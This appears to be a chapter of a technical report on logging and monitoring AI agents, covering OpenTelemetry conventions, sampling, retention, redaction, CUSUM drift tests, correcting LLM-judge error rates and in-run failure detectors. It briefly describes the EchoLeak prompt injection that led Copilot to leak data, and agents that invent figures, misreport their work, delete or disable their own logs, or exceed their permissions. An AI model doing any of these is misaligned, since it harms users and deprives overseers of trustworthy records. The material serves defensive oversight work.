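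In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI into a separate repository so that they could change independently of its other conventions. On 21 August they were still in development and had no official release, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Operators can reasonably adopt them now, since the alternative is usually a private scheme that no other tool can read. But they should expect to convert old logs or maintain two sets of names for a while.

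The conventions would have helped only a little with the changed default setting in the earlier tax example. In April 2026 the fields for a model call included temperature, which controls randomness, but not the level of reasoning. A field for that level would have been empty anyway, because the agent's developer had never set it. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens, which could have shown a sudden drop from the Monday of the change.

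### Keeping every run or only a sample

Full logs take up space and contain personal data, so an operator may keep only a random sample of runs. Whether that is sensible depends on the fault the operator needs to diagnose.

If a fault affects one run in a thousand and the operator keeps 5% of runs, a given run has a one in 20,000 chance of being both faulty and in the log.

| Runs | Faulty runs expected | Faulty runs expected in the sample | Chance that the sample contains none |
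|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 1 | 37% |
| 60,000 | 60 | 3 | 5% |

If an operator logs one in twenty of its 10,000 weekly runs, a fault that occurs in one run in a thousand will affect about ten users in the first week, but the log will most likely contain no example of it. The operator needs 60,000 runs for a 95% chance of logging at least one example, compared with 3,000 under full logging. When a particular customer complains, the chance that their run is in the log is only one in twenty.

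The same sample works well for detecting a general decline. Five per cent of 10,000 runs is 500, and if 90% of all answers are good, the share of good answers in the sample will usually be between 87% and 93%. A fall to 85% would probably show within a week. A small tax firm with 100 runs a week would have a sample of only five, which is too few to be useful, so it should keep all 100.

In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep it. This uses few resources, and the store never receives personal data from the runs it discards. The decision must cover the whole run, because if each of the six spans in the rental trace had a separate 5% chance of being kept, a complete trace would survive about once in 64 million runs.

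Head sampling can use only what is known at the start. OpenTelemetry lists five fields that developers should supply when a span opens because they may matter for sampling. These are the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port, and none of them shows whether the run will go wrong.

In tail sampling, the software holds all of a run's spans until the run ends, then keeps or discards them. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 weekly runs end with an error, a low evaluation score or an unusual length. The operator keeps all of these and 5% of the other 9,800, a total of 690 runs, or about 7%. If all ten runs with the rare fault have one of these signs, the log will contain all of them.

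The rental run's status was OK, it passed its evaluation and it took eight seconds, so tail sampling would give it the same 5% chance of being kept as a healthy run. A rule to keep every run with an empty search result would catch it, but someone has to think of it beforehand. A user's complaint may also arrive days after the software has discarded the run.

Tail sampling has practical drawbacks too. Spans from several services have to reach the same place before the software can decide whether to keep them, and an agent that works all day fills a large temporary store. Tail sampling also distorts averages taken from the log. In the example, 29% of the stored runs have a warning sign, compared with 2% of all runs. To correct for this, anyone estimating quality from the log has to count each randomly chosen run twenty times.

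### Storage and retention

Much of a full log is repeated text. At each step, the model usually receives the whole conversation so far, and a span that stores the full input copies all of it again. If each step adds 1,000 tokens (about 4 kilobytes of text), a 10-step run stores 55,000 tokens, or 220 kilobytes. A 100-step run stores about 5 million tokens, or 20 megabytes, although only 100,000 of those tokens are new text.

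At 10,000 runs a week, these longer runs would fill about 10 terabytes a year. If the operator stored each message once and had the spans refer to it, the total would fall to about 200 gigabytes. This saves more space than keeping only a 5% sample of runs, and it loses none of them. The log must then also record when the agent shortens or summarises its history, because otherwise nobody can reconstruct what the model received.

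Operators also have to decide when to delete logs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after it detected a breach of its usage policy.

A 30-day log would have been too short for the tax firm with the changed default setting. Its administrator needed four weeks to be fairly sure that the answers had become worse, and by then the log would have held 400 runs under the new setting and only about 29 under the old one. Operators should keep logs for at least as long as they need to notice the slowest fault to detect, plus a period of normal operation for comparison. They can reduce the cost by keeping only a random sample of the older runs.

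### Missing links and altered records

An agent's log can be incomplete even when every component is logged. The tax agent's developer may log the model calls while the database company logs the searches under its own identifiers, and the model provider may add instructions that neither of them can see. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's context is spread across companies in this way, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent received.

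Logs often have gaps where one agent hands work to another. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that existing methods record each agent's own activity well but are less consistent about the exchanges between agents. Separate records from the sender and the receiver must also be linked. Converting all the records to one format makes them easier to search, but the same word may still mean different things. In one service "success" may mean that a refund request arrived, and in another that the customer received the money.

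Some facts never enter the agent's log. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session. They recommend that developers also record a tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart, before, during and after the agent uses the tool.

An agent may also be able to change its own log. If it can run commands on the machine that stores the log, it may delete the files, perhaps by accident while freeing disk space. A coding agent could disable the wrapper while editing the program it runs in. To protect existing records, the exporter can promptly send spans to a separate store where the agent's account can add records but not change or delete them. If all tool calls must pass through a gateway, recording there continues even when the wrapper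 is off. Administrators can then compare the number of calls in the two records, since a difference means one of them is incomplete.

An agent's own summary of its work cannot replace a log, because the summary may be wrong. In the rental example, the model could have written that it found the repair costs in the ledger, but the wrapper's record of the empty result in span 4 would contradict that.

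### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues wrote their recommendations for people who investigate incidents in which an agent caused harm. They divide the possible causes into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it worked, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The model's reasoning text, responses and actions can provide evidence about all three.

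The central recommendation is that developers and deployers store by default the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, such as filters and the code that interprets the model's output. Each record should include a time, location data, anonymised identifiers for the user and session, and an identifier for the model or component. Incident reports should give the exact version of the model and system, and settings such as temperature and random seed, so that investigators can try to repeat the run. Developers should also keep a list of changes to the model, its training and the surrounding code.

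The paper uses the example of EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could cause the assistant to reveal private data. It is unclear from public information whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or recognized the difference and followed the hidden instructions anyway. The text of the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's reasoning would help investigators determine which happened, which affects what repair would be adequate.

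Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can buy things through a user's account. The tax-advice agent's logs would qualify for this longer period. They accept that a full investigation may be impossible where a provider has agreed not to store a customer's data.

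These recommendations draw on accident investigation in fields such as aviation. Ezell and colleagues did not test how often a complete log leads investigators to the right cause, or what such logs cost. Their case for recording versions and tool results is still strong, because investigators can't reliably recover either afterward. The case for storing every word is weaker where the text is highly sensitive and a failure would do little harm.

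### Protecting the people in the log

A complete log of the tax-advice agent would contain clients' names, incomes and family circumstances. OpenTelemetry warns that the fields for prompts and outputs are likely to contain such information, and lets developers filter or shorten them.

Ezell and colleagues recommend redacting personal details from incident reports, while the developer keeps the fuller log for investigators. Careless redaction can destroy evidence. If the agent confused two clients and the software replaced both names with "[name]", the mistake would disappear from the log. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "client A" and "client B", would keep the mistake visible, though someone who knew the clients might still recognise them from the remaining details.

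Aggregation keeps totals instead of text. A daily count of ledger searches that returned nothing would reveal little about any client unless the group was very small. The count could show that a fault had started, but not which clients had received an invented figure.

An operator can also keep the full text and restrict who may read it. This preserves the evidence, but Ezell and colleagues warn that the restriction leaves fewer people able to check an investigation or learn from it. Stored text remains exposed to theft and legal demands, no matter how few employees can open it.

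The three methods work best on different parts of the log. Times, token counts, error codes and version numbers contain little personal information, so the tax firm could keep them for years and let all its administrators use them. It could keep the text of questions, search results and answers for a few months, in a separate store that only two or three people can open and that records each access.

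## Detecting a fall in performance across many runs

To detect performance degradation, an operator chooses a measure of the agent's performance and records its normal value as a baseline. The operator then scores new runs as they finish. A monitor compares the scores with the baseline and alerts the administrator when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The statistical methods for this comparison are decades old and come largely from factories and hospitals. Scoring the runs is harder because often nobody knows whether a run succeeded.

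### Which measure to watch

| Measure | When it responds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Response time and cost per run | Within minutes | Both can improve while the answers get worse |
| Task success, scored by a judge | Within minutes or hours | The judge makes mistakes, and its error rates can change |
| Corrections by people | Within hours or days, when someone uses the answer | The count falls if people stop checking |
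| User ratings | Over days or weeks, because few users leave them | Dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones |
| Task success, confirmed by the outcome | After weeks or months | Events outside the agent's control also affect the outcome |

A large accounting firm could learn within minutes that its tax-advice agent had slowed down, but might wait months to learn that the tax office had rejected a return. This delay makes it tempting to rely on whatever can be measured quickly. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops raised this problem as the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching wherever data is easy to get. Cost and response time are good for catching outages and overspending, but they are weak evidence of quality, as in the earlier case of the changed default setting.

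The accountant corrects the agent's drafts as part of ordinary work, so software can compare each draft with the version sent to the client and count the changed figures. Ratings accumulate more slowly. If users rate 3% of 1,000 daily runs, the firm gets only 30 ratings a day. For most operators, the best main measure is task success as scored by a judge, provided that people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

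### Setting a baseline

Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The precision of both depends on how many runs the operator scored while the agent was working normally. If 8% of 560 runs fail, the agent's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 10%. With 5,000 runs, the margin of error shrinks to about 0.75 percentage points either way.

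The baseline should come from a period that people have checked, and it should stay fixed until the operator deliberately changes the agent. Some monitors instead compare each week with the one before. If the failure rate rises by half a percentage point a week, no single week looks unusual, but after six weeks the rate has risen by three points.

### A test with a fixed number of runs

Suppose the firm's agent normally fails in 8% of runs, and the operator wants to know if that rises to 11%. The simplest test scores a fixed number of runs and alerts the operator if the number of failures reaches a limit.

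The operator first decides how much risk of error to accept. Here it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the agent is healthy and a 20% chance of missing the fall (statisticians call this 80% power). If it already knows the baseline precisely, the number of runs it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.08 × 0.92) + 0.842 × √(0.11 × 0.89)) ÷ 0.03]² ≈ 560

The square roots measure how much single results vary at each failure rate. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% and 20% risks, and 0.03 is the size of the fall. The monitor alerts at 56 failures in 560 runs, compared with about 45 for a healthy agent and about 62 for the degraded one.

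An operator without a reliable baseline would need about 1,180 runs from before the suspected fall and another 1,180 from after it. Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it.

The test is valid only if the operator waits for the full 560 runs. An operator who recalculates after every run and alerts the first time the failure rate looks high will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

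### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, allows a decision after every run. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* traces it to a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. The monitor keeps a running total that starts at zero. After each run it adds a score, which is the natural logarithm of how much more likely the result is at the degraded failure rate than at the baseline rate:

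- A failure adds ln(0.11 ÷ 0.08) = 0.318.
- A success subtracts 0.033, because ln(0.89 ÷ 0.92) = −0.033.

If the total would go below zero, the monitor sets it to zero. When the total reaches 4, the monitor alerts.

One failure outweighs nine successes but not ten, so the total tends to rise when more than about 9.4% of runs fail. Thirteen failures in a row are enough to trigger an alert. Without the floor at zero, a thousand healthy runs would lower the total by about 5, and after a fall in performance the total would take about 900 runs to get back to where it started.

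The threshold of 4 determines both the false-alarm rate and the detection delay. With unrounded scores, the average change per run is −0.00502 when the agent is healthy and +0.00552 after the fall. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Abraham Wald, then gives:

- Healthy runs per false alarm ≈ (e⁴ − 4 − 1) ÷ 0.00502 ≈ 9,900
- Average runs to detect the fall ≈ (4 + e⁻⁴ − 1) ÷ 0.00552 ≈ 550

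According to *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Settings* (2018), Wald's method does not account for overshoot, the amount by which the last score takes the total past the threshold. Both true figures are therefore somewhat larger. The delay is also calculated as if the total were at zero when performance falls. If the total is higher, the alert comes sooner.

The operator can choose a different threshold. The table applies the same approximation to four of them.

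| Threshold | Healthy runs per false alarm | Runs to detect the fall | At 1,000 scored runs a day | At 100 scored runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,200 | 370 | False alarm every 3 days, delay of 9 hours | False alarm every 32 days, delay of 4 days |
| 4 | 9,900 | 550 | False alarm every 10 days, delay of 13 hours | False alarm every 99 days, delay of 5.5 days |
| 5 | 28,000 | 730 | False alarm every 28 days, delay of 17 hours | False alarm every 9 months, delay of 7 days |
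| 6 | 79,000 | 910 | False alarm every 79 days, delay of 22 hours | False alarm every 2 years, delay of 9 days |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 makes false alarms eight times rarer and lengthens the delay by about two-thirds. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) shows that, in general, the interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. A firm with 1,000 scored runs a day should probably choose 6, because it would still detect the fall within a day.

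The fixed test does slightly worse than CUSUM. If the operator repeated it on consecutive batches of 560 runs, it would raise a false alarm about once in 11,200 healthy runs. It would need 700 runs on average to detect the fall, even if the fall began at the start of a batch. CUSUM's advantage is greater when the fall is severe. If the failure rate jumped to 20%, CUSUM would alert after roughly 100 runs, while the fixed test would still not alert until the end of the batch.

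### What can upset the false-alarm rate

If a test averages one false alarm in 9,900 runs, the intervals between false alarms still vary widely, and about half are shorter than 6,800 runs. Crowder (2023), in *Statistical Framework for Planning a Shelf Life Program with Binary Performance Data*, therefore recommends designing the test around the median interval. Crowder applied CUSUM to past inspection results for an electronic part made for the US nuclear weapons programme. The test raised an alarm around part 1,800, where four parts had failed within a stretch of 61. The overall failure rate was 0.2%, better than the 0.5% target, so the average would not have revealed this cluster.

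The calculation also assumes that the results of successive runs are independent. This is often untrue for agents, for example when a user retries a question that the agent can't answer or a database outage spoils twenty runs in a row. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, calculated the effect for a process with a 1% failure rate. A correlation of only 0.10 between successive results cut the average interval between false alarms from 29,249 observations to 12,661.

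An inaccurate baseline can do more damage. If the agent normally fails on 9.4% of runs but the operator has recorded 8%, the test at threshold 4 will raise a false alarm roughly every 1,500 runs. Operators can check for both problems by replaying several months of healthy logs through the monitor and counting the alerts. They can also treat repeated attempts at the same question as one run.

Cost and response time need a different score because they aren't recorded as successes and failures. *Real-Time Nonparametric Anomaly Detection* ranks each new value against stored values from healthy runs. If p is the share of healthy runs that cost more than the new run, the monitor adds ln(0.2 ÷ p) to the total. The operator can change the 0.2. A run that costs more than 95% of healthy runs adds 1.39, and a run of median cost subtracts 0.92. A single expensive run has little effect, but a series of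 them raises the total enough to trigger an alert.

### Scoring runs when nobody knows the right answer

In the example so far, the monitor has had the true result of each run, success or failure. In practice, according to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, the true results are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The usual substitute is a judge model that flags the runs it classifies as failures.

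Suppose the judge flags 54.8% of the runs that really failed (its detection rate) and 5.2% of the good ones (its false-flag rate). These figures come from an experiment on finding faults in single runs. If F is the true failure rate, d the detection rate and f the false-flag rate, the judge's flags come from two sources:

flag rate = d × F + f × (1 − F) = f + (d − f) × F

Rearranging this gives the correction:

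F = (flag rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

With a true failure rate of 8%, the judge flags 0.052 + 0.496 × 0.08 = 9.2% of runs, and at 11% it flags 10.7%. A three-point rise in the failure rate therefore raises the flag rate by only 1.5 points. The raw flag rate slightly overstates the failure rate before the fall in performance and slightly understates it afterward, which makes the agent look more stable than it is.

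The weaker signal takes longer to detect. The fixed test would need about 2,440 runs instead of 560. A CUSUM test designed for the flag rates, and set to give one false alarm in 9,900 runs, would detect the fall after about 1,430 runs instead of 550. For a firm with 100 scored runs a day, the average delay grows from less than a week to about two weeks.

The correction is an old one from medicine, where researchers used it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows how to calculate the uncertainty in the corrected estimate. To estimate d and f, the operator needs a calibration set, which is a sample of runs that both people and the judge have scored.

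A small calibration set leaves a wide margin of error. With 100 failed runs and 100 good ones, the formula from Lee and colleagues gives the 11% estimate a margin of plus or minus eight points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of other runs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false-flag rate, because most runs are good. Lee and colleagues therefore propose labelling a small pilot sample first, then dividing the remaining labels between good and failed runs according to the judge's errors. In this case, labelling about 157 good runs and 43 failed ones instead would reduce the margin to about seven points.

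An operator can still detect a three-point change, because an error in f shifts the estimates before and after the fall by the same amount and cancels out when the operator subtracts one from the other. With the same 200 labelled runs, calibration would add only about 0.6 of a point of uncertainty to the estimated rise. An operator can therefore watch the raw flag rate for changes and use the correction to estimate their size.

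### When the judge's error rates change

The errors cancel only if the judge makes them equally often before and after the change. Suppose performance falls after a switch to a new model version that writes more persuasive wrong answers, and the judge now detects only 35% of failures. If 11% of runs fail, the judge flags 8.5% of all runs, fewer than the 9.2% it flagged before the change. If the operator corrects this figure with the old error rates, the failure rate seems to have improved from 8% to 6.6%.

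*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from a benchmark of academic subjects. It measured each judge's quality as its detection rate minus its false-flag rate, the quantity in the denominator of the correction (0.496 in the tax example). On biology questions, one judge scored 0.09 when assessing Gemma's answers and 0.38 when assessing Qwen's. When Fiedler used a single set of error rates for both models, the corrected comparison could put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the judges were more consistent and the correction worked fairly well.

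In Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison between two models was worse than the raw one when the judge's quality differed enough between them. An operator that changes the agent's model should therefore label a new calibration set before trusting a comparison with the old model.

A method called PPI++ is safer after such a change. People label a random sample of the new version's runs and calculate the sample's failure rate. The operator then adjusts that rate by part of the difference between the judge's flag rate on all runs and its flag rate on the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment is small, and the estimate stays close to the rate from the human labels. PPI++ performed well in Fiedler's simulations even when the judge's quality differed between models, but it requires people to label runs from every new version.

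The judge may also change while the agent stays the same, for example when the judge's provider updates its model. To detect this, the operator can keep a few hundred old runs and have the judge score them again every week. The runs stay the same, so a lasting shift in their scores means that the judge has changed.

### Allowing for harder questions

Suppose 80% of the firm's questions are simple, with a failure rate of 5%, and the other 20% are complex, with a failure rate of 20%. The overall failure rate is 8%. During tax season, the share of complex questions rises to 40%. The overall rate then rises to 11%, as in the earlier example, even though the agent's failure rate on each kind of question hasn't changed.

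Surgeons have the same problem, because a surgeon who accepts the sickest patients will lose more of them. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgical performance, describes a version of CUSUM that allows for each patient's expected risk, which is estimated from a statistical model of past cases. In the model used in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, a patient with a risk score of 0 has about a 2.5% chance of dying, and one with a score of 30 has about a 20% chance.

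For a run with an expected failure rate p, the score is

- ln[R ÷ (1 − p + R × p)] after a failure
- ln[1 ÷ (1 − p + R × p)] after a success

where R is the increase in the odds of failure that the operator wants to detect. A rise from 8% to 11% corresponds to an R of about 1.42. A failure then adds 0.331 on a simple question but only 0.271 on a complex one. A success subtracts 0.021 on a simple question and 0.081 on a complex one. If the agent is healthy, the total tends to fall on both kinds of question, so a harder mix alone doesn't push it towards an alert.

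The operator has to judge difficulty from the request itself and shouldn't use the number of steps or tokens. A failing agent often takes more steps, which would make its requests look harder, and adjusting for difficulty would then hide the failures that the monitor is meant to find.

### Falls that affect one group

A tax firm's average can hide a rise in failures on one kind of question, just as a developer's total can hide a rise at one firm. Suppose 5% of the firm's questions concern farms, and a change in the law raises the failure rate on these questions from 8% to 30%. The firm's overall failure rate rises only to 9.1%. The fixed test would need about 3,900 runs to detect that increase, or about four days at 1,000 runs a day. A separate test on the farm questions would need only about 20 of them, which arrive in less than half a day.

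Checking many groups creates more chances for a false alarm. If the operator tests 20 healthy groups each week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect one false alarm a week. With CUSUM, separate totals don't add false alarms if each run counts towards only one group. Twenty totals with a threshold of 4 would together raise about one false alarm per 9,900 healthy runs, the same as a single total. False alarms increase when the operator divides the same runs in several ways, such as by client, office and tool.

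Small changes still take a long time to detect in small groups. With 50 farm questions a day, CUSUM would take 11 days to detect a rise from 8% to 11%.

### Fixed test tasks on a schedule

An operator can avoid some of these problems by giving the live agent the same test tasks every night, which keeps the mix of tasks constant. People have worked out the answers in advance, so a simple program can often check the results without a judge.

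Repeating the same tasks also reduces random variation. Suppose an agent always succeeds on 80 of 100 test tasks and has a 60% chance on each of the other 20. Its average is 92%, as in the live example, but the nightly result usually varies by 2.2 points, compared with 2.7 for 100 new questions drawn at random. A three-point fall would take about four nights to detect instead of six. Operators can also use the repeated tasks to monitor both the average result and how much results vary.

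The test runs must use the same tools, data and default settings as real runs. The test tasks also become outdated. If the law changes and the agent keeps giving the old answer, the old test will still mark it correct.

When an alert arrives, test tasks checked without a judge and old runs rescored by the judge help to separate the possible explanations.

| Explanation for more flagged live runs | Fixed test tasks | Old runs rescored by the judge |
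|---|---|---|
| The agent has become worse | More failures, if the tasks cover the fault | No change |
| The questions have become harder | No change | No change |
| The judge has changed | No change | Different scores |
| Ordinary variation | No change | No change |

A harder mix of questions and ordinary variation look the same in the table. The administrator can tell them apart by comparing the share of complex questions with its usual level and scoring another batch of runs. If the rise persists and neither the mix nor the judge explains it, the fault is probably in something the test tasks don't cover.

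### Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring

A monitor can also track several measures together. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) proposes Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring, which expresses each measure as the number of standard deviations from its recent average and combines the measures into five scores: capability and efficiency, robustness, safety and ethics, interaction with people, and economic impact.

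The method raises an alert if one of the five scores moves too far from its moving average. It also checks whether the combination of scores is unusual, using a statistic called the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the scores normally move together. If safety and efficiency usually rise and fall together, a jump in efficiency alongside a drop in safety will register as unusual, even if neither score is extreme. In principle, this could catch the changed default setting, which made the agent cheaper and its answers worse.

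Shukla simulated agents at work on software, data quality and credit reports, introduced faults and repeated each experiment ten times. For goal drift, in which agents depart from their instructions, the results were:

| Method | Average detection delay | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each measure | 12.3 seconds | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 seconds | 2.8% |
| Combined distance only | 10.1 seconds | 3.1% |
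| Full method | 5.6 seconds | 0.9% |

The results are weak evidence of how the method would perform in real deployments. The paper mentions 8,400 events from a working office assistant, labelled by two people, but gives no separate results for them. Its figures also conflict. It reports an improvement over fixed limits of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds across the types of fault, but the delays for goal drift differ by 6.7 seconds. The low false-positive rate depends on the chosen sensitivity, and rises to 7.5% when the method has to catch 95% of faults. Even a rate of 0.9% would mean about 13 false alarms a day if it applied to each check and checks ran every minute.

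The moving average also makes slow degradation harder to detect. At the default setting, each update moves the average a quarter of the way to the current score. Ten updates after a lasting fall, the gap has shrunk to about 6% of its original size, so the average nearly matches the agent's lower score. The method suits sudden shifts better than a decline from 92% to 89% over several weeks, which an operator still needs a fixed baseline to detect.

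### Pooling results across uses

Many organisations use one model for several jobs, each with too few runs to detect a fall in performance quickly. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes organising monitors around shared capabilities, such as summarising or translating. In its example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, write consultation notes and prepare discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in each. The reports are too sparse to reveal a pattern in any one job, but together they show that the model omits details when the input is too long.

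If three jobs each have 200 scored runs a week, the 560-run test takes nearly three weeks on each job separately but less than one week on their pooled runs. This works only if the fault affects all three jobs. If the failure rate rises from 8% to 11% in just one, the combined rate rises only to 9%, and the pooled test needs about 4,700 runs, or eight weeks. An operator should therefore keep the separate tests as well.

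Kellogg and colleagues suggest that judges screen the output often and people review the flagged cases. The judge in the tax example misses 45% of the failures, so reviewers also need a random sample of unflagged runs. The proposal is plausible, but the hospital example is hypothetical, and Kellogg and colleagues leave the thresholds and the frequency of checks for later work. They accept that very risky uses will probably still need their own monitoring.

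### Configuring a monitor on Google Cloud

Commercial platforms now offer much of the scoring as a standard feature. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* describes a loop that usually runs every ten minutes. The loop samples recent traces, sends them to an evaluation service for scoring, and writes the results to the log and a dashboard. An administrator can open a single run from a chart of average scores and read the reason for its score.

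To create a monitor, the administrator chooses:

- the agent, and all its traces or only those that match a filter, such as a minimum duration or token count
- the measures, such as safety, from a standard list or of the operator's own design
- the percentage of traffic to score
- the maximum number of runs to score in each loop, to limit the cost

The agent's telemetry must include the text of prompts and responses, the system instructions and the tool definitions. Recording this text is opt-in, so if an operator keeps the default setting, the monitor will run but its dashboard will be empty.

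The choice of which runs to score affects what the monitor can detect. If the firm with 1,000 runs a day scores 10% of them, its average delay in detecting the three-point fall grows from 13 hours to 5.5 days, even with a perfect judge. A cap on each loop gives less weight to busy periods. When the provider lowered the default reasoning level, a filter for long runs would have excluded many of the affected runs because they had become shorter.

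The setup steps don't include a baseline, a correction for the judge's errors or a rule for deciding when a fall is real. Operators have to add these themselves, for example by feeding the exported scores into a CUSUM test. Otherwise, the monitor only produces a chart, and someone has to notice that the line has dropped.

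## Detecting abnormal execution within a single run

A monitor needs a standard to compare a run with if it is to recognise abnormal behaviour while the run is in progress. The standard can be a written rule, the agent's tool results, the behaviour of earlier healthy runs, or a language model's judgement of what the agent should be doing. Each standard suits a different kind of detector and leaves different faults undetected.

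### Seven kinds of abnormal run

| Abnormality | Example from the tax-advice agent | What a monitor could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | It searches for the same private ruling eleven times, changing a word or two each time | Repeated calls with similar results |
| Cascade of tool errors | The ledger service times out, and every later calculation fails for lack of data | A series of error codes |
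| Drift from the goal | Asked about the sale of a rental property, it starts planning the client's pension | Text that has less and less to do with the request |
| Corrupted content | A search returns half a ruling, or the ruling for the wrong year, and the agent relies on it | A malformed result, or nothing if the text is well formed |
| Silent abandonment | The run ends after the second search, with no answer and no error | An empty final step |
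| Invented result | It reports repair costs that no search returned | A figure with no source |
| Action beyond the task | Asked only for advice, it amends the client's tax return | A tool call outside its permissions |

One abnormality can lead to another. When a tool fails, the agent may retry in a loop, or give up and invent the figure it should have returned. Loops can also involve several agents. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent operations describes agents that keep handing work to new subagents until the system reaches a depth limit or times out. The survey also notes that an agent may exceed its permissions by following instructions in a malicious document or tool result.

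Some faults leave no sign in the structure of a run. The same survey gives the example of an expenses agent that classifies a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and reimburses it. The agent reads the receipt, classifies the expense, checks the policy and submits the claim in the right order, and every span succeeds. Only a detector that analyzes the meaning of the text could catch the error.

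### Dubey's test runs

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of detectors. It uses 2,823 agent runs in 25 sets, produced with three agent frameworks. The agents ran on small models (Qwen 2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) or on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025.

Dubey caused most of the failures deliberately, for example by corrupting a search result at a chosen step. This makes it possible to measure how soon an alarm follows the fault, but natural faults may look different. It is also unclear how realistic the runs are overall, because the paper reports 770 runs with real tools in one place and describes all the runs as using real tools in another.

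### Fixed rules

A fixed rule checks counts and tool calls, then allows or stops the next step. The usual rules limit the number of steps, the money spent, and the tools and records the agent may use. They take almost no compute to run.

Suppose healthy runs of the tax agent rarely take more than 15 steps, and the operator sets a limit of 30. An agent that starts looping at step 4 would waste 26 steps before the limit stops it. A rule that detects loops can stop it sooner. After Dubey added a circuit breaker to the test agents, all five looping runs ended at step 10 instead of step 30.

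An agent may have good reason to repeat a call, such as checking every minute whether a slow report is ready. One method in the log-analysis survey by Wang and colleagues looks for repeated patterns of calls and also compares their content, so an agent that reads a new page of results each time is less likely to trigger an alarm.

Permission rules can block an action before it happens, which matters most when the action is irreversible. They can also reveal violations in runs that appear successful. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines five rules for a simulated retail agent, covering order status, replacement lists, stock, product variants and refund destinations, and applies them to 359 stored runs. The benchmark had marked 265 of these runs as successful, but 21 of those had broken at least one rule, most often by acting on an order whose status no longer allowed it.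 In five of the 21, the retail software never rejected the forbidden action, so it enforced less than the written policy required.

A rule detects only the faults its author had in mind, so a set of rules can miss most failures. In the same audit, 75 of the 94 failed runs broke none of the five rules.

### Checks against tool results

A deterministic check compares what the agent claims with what its tools returned. It takes the tool results and the agent's output, and it reports a pass or names the check that failed. No language model is involved, so the running cost is negligible, although someone has to write the check. Dubey tested five:

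- A totals check recalculates the total in the answer from the tool results of that run.
- A coverage check confirms that the agent made every tool call that the task requires.
- A contract check compares each tool result with the forms that the tool can return.
- A grounding check traces every sum of money in the output to a tool result, or to a calculation from tool results.
- A completion check looks for a final step that is empty or contains only a tool call.

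The grounding check would have caught the invented repair costs in the earlier rental trace, because no search had returned that figure.

Dubey compared the totals and coverage checks with a statistical monitor on the same runs. Half of the comparison used a temperature of 0.2, the normal setting for these agents, and half used a more random setting of 0.9.

| | Totals check | Totals and coverage checks | Statistical monitor |
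|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, temperature 0.2 | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.2 | 0 of 63 | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Failures caught, temperature 0.9 | 65% | 96% | 40% |
| False alarms, temperature 0.9 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 (16%) |

At the normal temperature, the difference between 60% and 54% is about three failed runs out of 57, which is too small to matter. The difference in false alarms is much more convincing, though with 63 healthy runs, the checks' true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%.

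Dubey wrote the checks after studying failures in these same runs, which biased the results in the checks' favor. When the unchanged checks were applied to 120 new runs, the totals check caught 54% of failures and both checks together caught 93%, again with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. With Llama in place of Qwen, the checks caught all 110 failures, but that test included only ten healthy runs, so it adds little evidence about false alarms.

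Much of the success depends on the coverage check, which needs a list of the calls a task requires. An operator can write that list for a monthly rent statement, but not for an open question about capital gains tax, where nobody knows beforehand how many rulings the agent should read. Operators with open-ended work can expect results closer to those of the totals check, and worse results where the answer contains no figures.

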